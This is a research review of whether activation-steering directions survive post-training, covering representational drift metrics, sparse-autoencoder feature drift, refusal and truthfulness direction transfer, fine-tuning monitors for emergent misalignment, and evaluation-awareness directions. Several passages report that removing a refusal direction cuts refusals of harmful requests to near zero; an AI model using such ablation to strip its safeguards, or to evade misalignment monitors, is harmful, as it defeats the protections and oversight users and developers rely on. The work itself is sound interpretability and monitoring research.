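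The same paper reports drift for LoRA modifications, but these results probably don't show how far fine-tuning moves representations. Raju varied the adapters' rank from 1 to 64 and their initialisation scale from 0.001 to 0.1, but describes no training data, loss or training steps. The adapters appear to be random low-rank additions to the weights, used as a test perturbation alongside random noise and quantization. At rank 64, they produced 15.3% Shesha drift. A trained adapter of the same size could have a very different effect, since Shiromani's trained updates changed the output much more sharply than random ones did.

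This also limits Raju's advice to prefer Shesha to Procrustes for monitoring. In tests where accuracy fell by less than 1%, Procrustes raised an alarm in 44% of cases and Shesha in 7.3%. (A figure in the paper gives 38.7% and 6.5%.) Raju measured accuracy with a sentiment classifier cross-validated on the perturbed activations. Such a classifier can adapt to a rotation that would stop a frozen steering direction from working, so some of these false alarms might have been useful warnings for someone steering the model.

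Raju's figures cover only the final layer, but operators usually steer at the middle layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of four models, and found the largest changes in the later layers on every task. Raju's figures may therefore overstate drift in the middle layers.

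### The same features respond to different inputs

A sparse autoencoder can show what kind of change has occurred. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. The type that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use works in two steps:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

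The first step scores every feature and keeps only the $k$ highest scores. The second step multiplies each remaining feature's direction (its column of $W_{dec}$) by its score and adds up the results. Because only a few features are active at once, many come to represent a recognisable concept. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features and kept 100 per token.

These autoencoders were trained on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths, and then applied unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better with a quarter as much training data as the base autoencoders, and might have done better still with more.

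The activations themselves had moved. On identical web text, the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For these tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features each, the models shared about 18 to 67. Some of this turnover comes from the method, which counts only the top 100 features as active, so a tiny change can exclude a feature by moving it from 100th place to 101st. The old dictionary still described the new activations well, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations.

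Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" to describe directions that stay useful but are activated by different inputs. They tested for it on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated the chat model's refusal direction from its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Then, separately in the base and chat models, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The two sets shared only five features.

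They next combined each set to approximate the refusal direction and tried both approximations on the chat model:

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safety score after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | below 5% |

The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. It starts at 1.0, and removing the true refusal direction also lowers it to about 0.1. So features from the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, but an operator who looked for them by running harmful prompts through the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

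This is good evidence that instruction tuning reuses existing directions, though it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. A cosine of 0.51 also leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that remainder could be new. Prompts for the chat model used its own template, while prompts for the base model used a plain "instruction, response" layout, which may account for some of the difference between the feature sets.

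### Drift along a shared axis

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured drift along chosen behavioural directions to look for emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

They started with four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. From each one, they extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They kept these directions fixed during LoRA fine-tuning and regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model. For each trait $t$, with direction $d_t$, they calculated

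$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{h}_{new} - \bar{h}_{old}) \cdot d_t,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation over the prompts. The seven results form a drift vector, which breaks the movement of the mean into parts that have a behavioural meaning.

Training each model on four datasets with three random seeds gave 48 final drift vectors. One axis explained 78.6% of their variance. Movement along it mostly meant lower harmlessness, lower helpfulness and higher power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which could create such an axis artificially, but the axis remained dominant after a correction for the overlap.

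Distance along this axis alone does not distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Two Llama runs moved equally far, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained models on the same extreme-sports questions with either dangerous or safe answers. Safe training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. In all four models, less than 0.5% of answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training.

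Nghiem and colleagues then trained monitors to predict the rate of misaligned answers and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the LoRA weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Distance between mean activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
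| Distance along the shared axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| All seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven style directions, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

These results suggest that directions extracted before light LoRA training can still give useful readings afterwards, at least when a monitor is trained on labelled runs to interpret them. The monitors transferred less well to full fine-tuning, where they missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. Nghiem and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning or test whether the old directions could still steer the tuned models.

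### Relations among directions change too

A steering basis also depends on the angles between its directions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) studied these angles using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as two forms of benevolence, are close together, and conflicting ones are on opposite sides. With 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine for every pair.

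The researchers extracted a native direction for each value from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and correlated the measured cosines with the predicted ones. The rank correlation fell from 0.46 in the base model to 0.24 in the tuned one for directions made by subtracting average activations, and from 0.51 to 0.33 for a method based on sparse autoencoders. Directions from three other methods, which optimise a vector for its effect on the output, showed no clear relation to the theory in either version.

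So even if an operator extracts fresh directions after an update, corrections for cross-talk based on the old angles may be wrong. The size of the error is unclear because Abootorabi and colleagues compared each version's angles with the theory rather than with the other version's angles. They also subtracted the average of all 20 directions before calculating the cosines, which an operator adding the raw directions would not do. The base-to-tuned comparison covers only one pair of models.

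Instruction tuning seems to have disturbed the finer ordering of the values more than the broad division between compatible and conflicting ones. With the autoencoder method, the average gap in cosine similarity between related and opposing values barely changed, from 0.395 to 0.393.

### Why one similarity score cannot settle the fate of a direction

Suppose each input has a topic score $t$ and a behaviour score $b$. The scores are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. The old model represents them in three dimensions as $(10t,\ b,\ 0)$, so behaviour accounts for about 1% of the variance. The frozen direction is the second axis. The table shows four possible updates. Procrustes similarity is $1 - d/\|Y\|_F$, where $d$ is the Procrustes distance after centring.

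| Update | New activation | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Reading along the frozen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour moves to the unused axis | $(10t,\ 0,\ b)$ | 1 | 1 | Always zero |
| The behaviour disappears | $(10t,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.99995 | 0.90 | Always zero |
| An unrelated score $u$ replaces the topic | $(10u,\ b,\ 0)$ | 0.0001 | −0.41 | $b$, as before |
| Every activation shifts by $c$ | $(10t,\ b + c,\ 0)$ | 1 | 1 | $b + c$ |

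In the second row, CKA is $10{,}000 / (100\sqrt{10{,}001})$, because the topic's variance is 100 times the behaviour's and CKA squares that ratio. The score falls by only 0.00005 even though the behaviour has gone. Judging by either score, almost nothing has survived in the third row, but the frozen direction reads the behaviour exactly as it did before. The distance between means is zero in the first three rows, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

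These scores also measure activations at only one layer. If later layers start responding differently to the same activations, the effect of steering changes even when none of the scores shows any drift.

Raju's experiments on 35 sentence-embedding models support the same conclusion. Raju pushed each model's embeddings along a sentiment direction and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. The drop had a correlation of 0.10 with the original Shesha score, which uses no labels, and 0.96 with a version that compares the embeddings' distances with the sentiment labels. The experiments compared different models, not versions of one model, and did not involve generating text. Still, they suggest that an operator needs labelled examples of a behaviour to check whether its steering direction survived an update.

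## Do steering directions found before post-training still work afterwards?

The most direct test is to steer an updated model with the old direction and compare the effect with that of a direction found in the updated model itself. In Du's tests, the truthfulness direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B steered the post-trained versions about as well as their own directions did, but the base model's refusal direction barely worked on Meta's Instruct model.

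The experiment used two post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's Instruct model and an SFT model that the Tülu 3 project trained from the same base. Du treats the SFT model as an intermediate stage, but Meta did not build its Instruct model from it. The two models have different developers and training data, so a difference between them can't be attributed to preference training alone.

### The truthfulness direction still works

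Du used short statements from six subject areas, such as "The city of Paris is in France", each plainly true or false. The truthfulness direction was the average layer 12 activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. To steer, Du gave the model four labelled examples and a new statement, added or subtracted the direction at layers 8 to 12, and measured how strongly the model favoured TRUE or FALSE as its next word. Du always computed the direction from five subject areas and tested it on statements from the sixth.

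Let $P$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over the false statements, and let $\tilde{P}$ be the same figure after steering towards TRUE. The intervention effect is

$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P},$$

which is the share of the possible rise that steering achieves. If $P$ starts at −0.8 and steering lifts it to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.8, or 0.9. A mirrored formula covers true statements steered towards FALSE.

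| Subject of the statements | SFT model, native direction | SFT model, base direction | Instruct model, native direction | Instruct model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
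| Scientific facts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the Instruct model, replacing the native direction with the base direction changed the effect by between −0.03 and +0.04. The base direction did slightly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, possibly only because its vector was slightly longer. Du added each vector at its own length, and a longer vector has a stronger effect. Results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 were similar, with differences of 0 to +0.02 on its Instruct version.

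This is strong evidence about a narrow task. The model only had to choose between two words, in a plain-text layout that suits a base model. It was also reading text it had not written, and *From Simulation to Enaction* found that base and tuned activations are more alike in that condition. So the test doesn't show that the old direction would make a long answer from the Instruct model more or less honest.

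### The refusal direction mostly fails

To find a refusal direction, Du averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, tried every layer and token position, and kept the direction that steered best. The best direction came from the same layer in the base and post-trained versions of all three model families the search covered (layer 11 in Llama, 23 in Gemma and 13 in Qwen), so a change of layer does not explain the results. Du tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

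Adding a working refusal direction should make a model refuse harmless requests:

| Model | Refusals without steering | Native direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The direction found in the base Llama model raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. It had an even stronger effect on the SFT model but almost none on the Instruct model.

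Removing a working direction should lower refusals of harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals without steering | Native direction removed | Base direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Together, the two tables indicate that the base vector pointed the wrong way in these models. Addition depends on a vector's length, while removal depends only on its direction. If the base vector had merely been too short for Llama's Instruct model, adding it would have failed but removing it would have worked. Both failed on Llama, and both nearly failed on Gemma. This agrees with the very low cosine that Du measured between the base Llama direction and the two post-trained ones.

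In Qwen, by contrast, removing the base direction achieved almost 90% of the drop in refusals that removing the native direction did, while adding it achieved only 37% of the native rise. Du counts this as another failed transfer. In the toy example, however, rotating the direction weakens removal more than addition, so the Qwen results fit better with a base direction that points roughly the right way but is too short. A higher strength might correct that. This reading is tentative because the model has only half a billion parameters and the keyword count treats garbled answers as non-refusals.

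The SFT model shows why a native baseline is necessary. Removing its native direction lowered refusals by only 20 points, so even a perfect transfer from the base model would have had little effect. Without this baseline, the fact that removing the base direction changed nothing would look like a complete failure to transfer. When Du removed the SFT model's native direction from the Instruct model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. The direction itself therefore works, and the SFT model probably has another way of refusing that does not depend on it.

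Du suggests that the SFT model is unusually prone to refuse, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. The experiment can't test this because the two models are siblings. A test would need checkpoints from before and after preference training in a single run.

### Refusal directions differ by training method

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models from each of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained one with ordinary SFT, one with SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and one with ORPO, a form of preference training. They then extracted a refusal direction at every layer of each model.

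In all three families, the refusal direction after each method differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. The differences varied in size by layer. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged at layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. Llama's directions converged least.

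The choice of prompts explains little of this. When the researchers recomputed directions from random subsets of the prompts, the cosines mostly stayed above 0.9, but they fell to 0.7–0.8 in the earlier layers of the post-trained Qwen models.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not just the data, shapes the refusal direction, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for SFT. The reasoning-based models also learned from reasoning text written by GPT-4o. The study does show that models from the same base can end up with noticeably different refusal directions after safety training.

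They steered each model with its own direction, but the useful settings still differed. In Gemma, the direction stood out most at layers 22 to 26 after reasoning-based training and at layers 27 to 31 after SFT. Steering towards refusal at those layers, at a nominal strength of 20, cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points in the reasoning-based model and 8 points in the SFT model. An operator who extracts a new direction after retraining may therefore still have to choose a new layer and strength.

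The drop in accuracy from steering varied more between model families than between training methods. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the three Llama models scored 28.5% to 35.5% without steering and at most 4% at a steering strength of 10. Gemma's scores barely changed even at a strength of 20.

### Reasoning vectors keep part of their effect

The directions discussed so far were calculated by subtracting averages. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained theirs instead. They froze a model's weights, added a trainable vector to the residual stream at each layer, and trained only those vectors with RLVR on maths problems. They then moved all the vectors into a related model and measured its maths performance.

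In the table, 0 means the receiving model did no better than without vectors, and 1 means it gained as much as it does from its own vectors. "Math" is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics.

| Vectors moved from and to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | n/a |
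| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | n/a |
| Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | n/a |
| Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | n/a |

Vectors trained on a base model kept between 55% and 94% of their value after instruction tuning. Vectors trained on the tuned model transferred less well to the base model, and one set made the base model perform worse. Transfer was generally poor between the Instruct and Math versions, which had each diverged from the base differently.

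These ratios don't show how many points each model gained. If an Instruct model gains only a few points from its own vectors, a ratio of 0.94 describes a small effect, and random variation can change the ratio a lot.

It is also unclear how much of the transferred effect involved reasoning. Sinii and colleagues separately trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made answers start with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. A preference for an opening word could easily survive instruction tuning, even if the tuning changed how the model represents maths problems.

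The specific direction did matter, though. At two middle layers of the same model, the researchers trained new vectors perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's performance. Braun and colleagues had found that rather different vectors could steer the same behaviour equally well, but the maths vectors seem less replaceable. A low cosine similarity between an old and a new maths vector would therefore be a more serious warning.

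### Directions across successive training stages

Most operators calibrate a basis on a model that has already had some post-training, and the developer then trains that model further. The OLMo 3 models suit this question because their developer released checkpoints from several training stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied four checkpoints of the 7B and 32B versions: the base model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the final Think model, which reasons before answering.

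Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The researchers extracted a direction for it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator.

The cosine between the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints was always at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. The cosine between the base model and any later checkpoint was much lower, at 0.72 (about 44 degrees) for the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) for the 32B model. This fits Shiromani's measurements of OLMo 3, in which SFT changed the weights far more than the later stages. Some of the rotation may also come from the prompts, because the post-trained checkpoints use a chat template and the base model probably saw plainer text.

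Based on the toy example, the base model's direction would keep 72% of its effect on the 7B SFT model, while a direction found after SFT would keep 99.8% through DPO and the final stage. These figures are predictions from the cosines. In their tests, Heidari and colleagues apparently steered each checkpoint with the direction found in that checkpoint.

Those tests show that the response can change even when the direction hardly does. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for signs that the steered model had detected it was being tested. In the 7B model, the largest score increase from steering grew with every training stage and reached about 0.7 in the Think model. In the 32B model, the effect of steering was largest in the base version, weakened after SFT and DPO, and partly recovered in the Think model, where the largest increase was about 0.2. The claim in the paper's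 abstract that steering effects grow at every stage holds only for the 7B model.

The responsive layers were scattered across the base models, became fewer after SFT, and then stayed much the same. So for this direction, an operator would most need to recalibrate after SFT, and would mainly need to recheck the strength after later stages.

It is unclear how far these results extend to other behaviours, because on individual prompts the reading along the direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no better than with random directions. The direction might partly encode the wording of the contrast prompts, and preference training is unlikely to change much about how a model represents wording.

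### Steering can keep its effect and lose its precision

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff? (2026)* distinguishes efficacy, whether steering changes the target behaviour, from specificity, whether it changes only that behaviour. The transfer tests by Du and by Sinii and colleagues measure efficacy, so a direction could pass them and still have become unusable because of side effects.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025 workshop paper) compared steering against social bias in pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pre-trained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. An aggregate score did not show this difference, so an operator who relied on one could conclude that steering still worked after fine-tuning.

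Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they crowd into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled. The differences between activations would also have to crowd into fewer directions, because a steering direction is computed by subtracting activations, which cancels any vector they all share.

Native directions have side effects too. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* examined refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that these behaviours influenced each other unequally. A fair test of an old direction therefore compares its side effects with those of a native direction, with each applied at a strength that produces the same intended effect.

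### Does it matter whether a concept comes from pre-training?

Du attributes the contrast between truthfulness and refusal to their origins. On this account, a model develops its factual knowledge and its representation of truth during pre-training, and post-training leaves them largely unchanged. Post-training installs or reshapes the refusal of harmful requests, so the refusal direction changes. If this is right, an operator could re-extract only the directions for behaviours that post-training created.

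Another of Du's experiments supports the first half of this account. Du ran one version of a model on a true statement and copied its activation at a single layer and token into another version that was processing a false statement. If the second version then answered TRUE, it could evidently use the first version's representation of the fact. Copying from base to post-trained models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. These results suggest that the post-trained models had kept the old representations and added new ones.

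Du reports that in earlier work, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) likewise found similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The maths vectors of Sinii and colleagues also worked reasonably well after instruction tuning, which fits the same pattern because base models acquire much of their mathematical ability in pre-training.

The second half of the account is weaker, because the refusal direction does not seem to be entirely new. Du also cites Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models work on base models. The later layers of a base model must therefore already respond to such a direction. Galichin and colleagues likewise controlled refusal in the Gemma-2-2B chat model with a combination of features learned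 from base models.

Du's experiment with sibling models raises the same difficulty. Two developers trained Llama-3.1-8B separately, yet the refusal direction from one model worked well on the other. This would be very unlikely if each developer had installed refusal along an arbitrary new direction, because the space has thousands of dimensions. The result is much easier to explain if both reinforced something already in the base model, though similar training examples could also have contributed.

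Some pre-trained concepts also changed more than the account predicts. OLMo 3 could already distinguish evaluation from ordinary use before post-training, but SFT still rotated the direction for that distinction by 34 to 44 degrees. Models presumably also learn stereotypes during pre-training, since steering could suppress them in models that had only been pre-trained, but steering against them lost its precision after fine-tuning.

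In Du's tests, truthfulness and refusal differed in prompt format as well as origin. The truthfulness prompts used the same layout in every version, while the refusal prompts used a simple "User" and "Assistant" layout for the base Llama model and official chat templates for the others. The best token for extracting the refusal direction was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model, and the last in the Instruct model. Activations at different tokens of different templates would give somewhat different directions even if the weights had not changed. These differences can't fully explain why the base refusal direction failed, because Gemma's also failed even though its best position was the last token in both versions.

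The same extraction method may also have measured different things in different versions. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so averaging over harmful and harmless requests mostly captured how it represents harmful content. The Instruct model refused 98% of them, so the same calculation captured harmful content and the decision to refuse together. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, an operator would have labelled both vectors "refusal" although the base vector mostly represented harmful content. This would explain why the Instruct direction works on base models while the base direction fails on the Instruct model. It explains less well why the base direction produced refusals in 85% of the SFT model's answers to harmless requests.

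A more controlled experiment could decide between these explanations. It would use the same prompt layout and token position for both versions, and extract the base direction by contrasting harmful requests that the base model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. If that direction steered the Instruct model, the original failure would have come from measuring the wrong contrast. If it still failed, post-training would have changed the direction.

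Until someone tests this directly, a concept's origin is a rough guide to whether its direction will survive. A more practical clue is whether the behaviour was already clear and frequent in the version used for calibration. This was true of truth judgements on simple statements, whose direction survived, but not of refusal in the base model. A basis calibrated on an Instruct model has an advantage because the model already shows the behaviours the operator wants to control. The OLMo 3 directions were nearly identical after SFT, which is encouraging, but this result covers only one property in one model family. Neither it nor the results from Du's Instruct models show how a round of classic RLHF with a learned reward model would affect the directions.

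## Does steering written into the weights survive further training?

An operator can write a steering direction into a model's weights instead of adding it while the model runs. Later fine-tuning may counteract this edit. Glass and colleagues tested this on five models. Training barely changed the edits in the weights, but after SFT the models had lost, on average, about a quarter of the steering effect on one behaviour and more than two thirds on the other.

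### Building a direction into the weights

Each layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices. Given an input $z$, such a matrix $W$ writes $Wz$, and the amount it writes along a unit direction $d$ is $d^\top W z$. To build in steering, the operator replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W \pm a\,d\,d^\top W.$$

The plus sign amplifies what the matrix writes along $d$, and the minus sign reduces it. With $a = 0.5$, an output of 4 units along $d$ becomes 6 with the plus sign or 2 with the minus sign. The part of the output perpendicular to $d$ stays the same. The edited model needs no extra computation, and each layer can have its own $a$.

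The edit multiplies the existing component, so it can't create one that was missing. Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input, and no change to $W$ can do that, since a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. The constant has to go into a bias, a fixed vector that some layers add after the multiplication. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering vectors as this kind of change to the bias, and *WAQS* (2026) folds a combination of a linear map and a constant into the weights. Glass and colleagues edited only the matrices, so their results don't cover constant offsets.

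Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use a different edit, $W' = W + \alpha\,d\,\bar{w}^\top$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the matrix's rows. The size of the push depends on how well the input matches that average row, so the edit can add a component along $d$ that the matrix didn't output before. With a safety direction as $d$, the edit raised Yi-6B-Chat's refusals of harmful requests from 81.3% to 99.5%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, refusals rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. Glass and colleagues cite this work for their amplification formula, but the two edits differ enough that one might last longer than the other under further training.

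### Five models and two behaviours

Glass and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one copy of each model they amplified brevity, and in another they reduced refusal of harmful requests. They then trained all the weights of each steered model with either SFT or RLHF, for a total of 20 runs.

The SFT runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. The RLHF runs used PPO on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Few tests of steering include classic RLHF with a learned reward model.

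To measure brevity, the researchers asked 300 questions that invite long explanations, told the model to answer very briefly, and took the average length. To measure refusal, they had another language model judge the answers to 100 harmful requests. They defined preservation as

$$P = \frac{B - T}{B - S},$$

where $B$ is the measurement before steering, $S$ the measurement after steering, and $T$ the measurement after further training. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the behaviour returned to its original level. Above 1, training strengthened the effect.

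Llama-3.2-3B, for example, averaged 82.2 tokens before steering, 53.2 after steering and 54.6 after RLHF. Its preservation is (82.2 − 54.6) / (82.2 − 53.2) = 27.6 / 29.0, or 0.95.

| Model | Brevity after RLHF | Brevity after SFT | Reduced refusal after RLHF | Reduced refusal after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
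| Llama-3-8B | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.89 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The means average over large differences between models. SFT left the three Llama models' answers as short as steering had made them, or shorter, but it lengthened SOLAR's from 72.1 tokens to 128.2, slightly longer than before steering. Qwen's 0.29 makes a small loss look large, because steering had shortened its answers by only 14 tokens and SFT added back about 10.

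For refusal, the average rate fell from 90% to 6% after steering. It was 7% after RLHF and 61% after SFT.

These results don't show that RLHF weakens steering less than SFT does, because the two kinds of training used different data and the SFT learning rate was ten times the one PPO used for the model. For this reason, Glass and colleagues don't compare the methods. They ran most conditions only once, but five repeats of one RLHF condition gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the pattern.

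They argue that steering fades when the training data pushes against it. They estimate that 0.1% of OpenOrca's examples are refusals, or about 260 in the SFT runs, while few examples push directly against brevity. RLHF also penalised harmful answers, but it gave the models no refusals to copy. PPO can reward only what a model produces, and the steered models rarely refused, so there were probably few refusals to reward.

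This is plausible, but Glass and colleagues didn't test it by varying the share of refusals in the data. SOLAR also doesn't fit it well, because its brevity disappeared without any obvious pressure from the data.

### What the same training does to unsteered models

Preservation compares a trained model with one that has had no further training, so it counts changes that training would have caused anyway as effects of steering. Glass and colleagues also put the unsteered models through RLHF, and those models' answers shortened from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The steered models' answers averaged 60.7 tokens before RLHF and 59.4 after it.

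So the gap in answer length between steered and unsteered models narrowed from 47.1 tokens to 36.5. By this comparison, brevity steering kept about 77% of its effect through RLHF, not 103%. More than half of the narrowing comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers became much shorter under RLHF even without steering. Some of the narrowing may also reflect a floor, since answers that are already brief can't get much shorter. In relative terms, the steered models' answers were 44% shorter than the unsteered models' answers before RLHF and 38% shorter after it.

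By the same comparison, SOLAR's refusal edit apparently still had some effect after SFT. SFT raised the unsteered model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the steered model reached only 62%. The preservation of −0.04 would, on its own, suggest that SFT removed the steering completely.

Glass and colleagues don't report lengths for unsteered models after SFT, so it is unclear whether SFT undid SOLAR's brevity steering or simply made the model wordier.

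### The edit stayed when the behaviour returned

Training might have restored the old behaviour by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues calculated a vector recovery ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{trained}\| - \|d^\top W_{steered}\|}{\|d^\top W_{original}\| - \|d^\top W_{steered}\|}$$

The norm $\|d^\top W\|$ measures how strongly the matrix $W$ can write along $d$ across all possible inputs. The value of $\rho$ is 0 if training leaves that strength unchanged after the edit, and 1 if training restores the original strength.

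Training undid an average of 0.4% of the edit across all 20 runs (the recovery ratio $\rho$), and no more than 2% in any run. In the refusal runs with SFT, an average of 69% of the original behaviour came back, while $\rho$ averaged 1%. Across the 20 runs, $\rho$ was not significantly correlated with how much of the behaviour returned (correlation 0.23). A stricter measure, the share of the edit that the training update directly cancels, averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

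Training still changed the matrices along the steering direction $d$, by an average of 1.21% of their original strength there, compared with 0.55% along random directions. The update mostly made the matrices write along $d$ in response to different inputs. In the six runs where this comparison is cleanest, the new pattern of inputs had a cosine of 0.071 with the original one, an angle of about 86 degrees.

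Glass and colleagues conclude that the models restored the behaviour through other pathways. Their measurements show that training didn't reverse the edit, but not that the restored behaviour is independent of $d$. As with the earlier rank-one update, a change with a small norm can still have a large effect on particular inputs.

Suppose an edit removed all the output along $d$ from a matrix with 4,096 inputs. Training could then restore 64% of that output for an input that matched the original pattern only by chance, while $\rho$ rose to only 0.01. Inputs that strongly evoke a behaviour probably matched the original pattern better than chance, so training would restore a smaller share of their output. To find out how much, researchers would have to measure the activations along $d$ on the relevant prompts before and after training.

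### Factual edits can fail while their weights stay fixed

Research on knowledge editing, which changes weights to replace a stored fact, gives clearer evidence that an edit can stop working without being reversed. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models. More edits failed when they trained only the unedited layers than when they trained every layer. Training only the unedited layers left the edited weights unchanged, so changes elsewhere in the model must have caused those failures.

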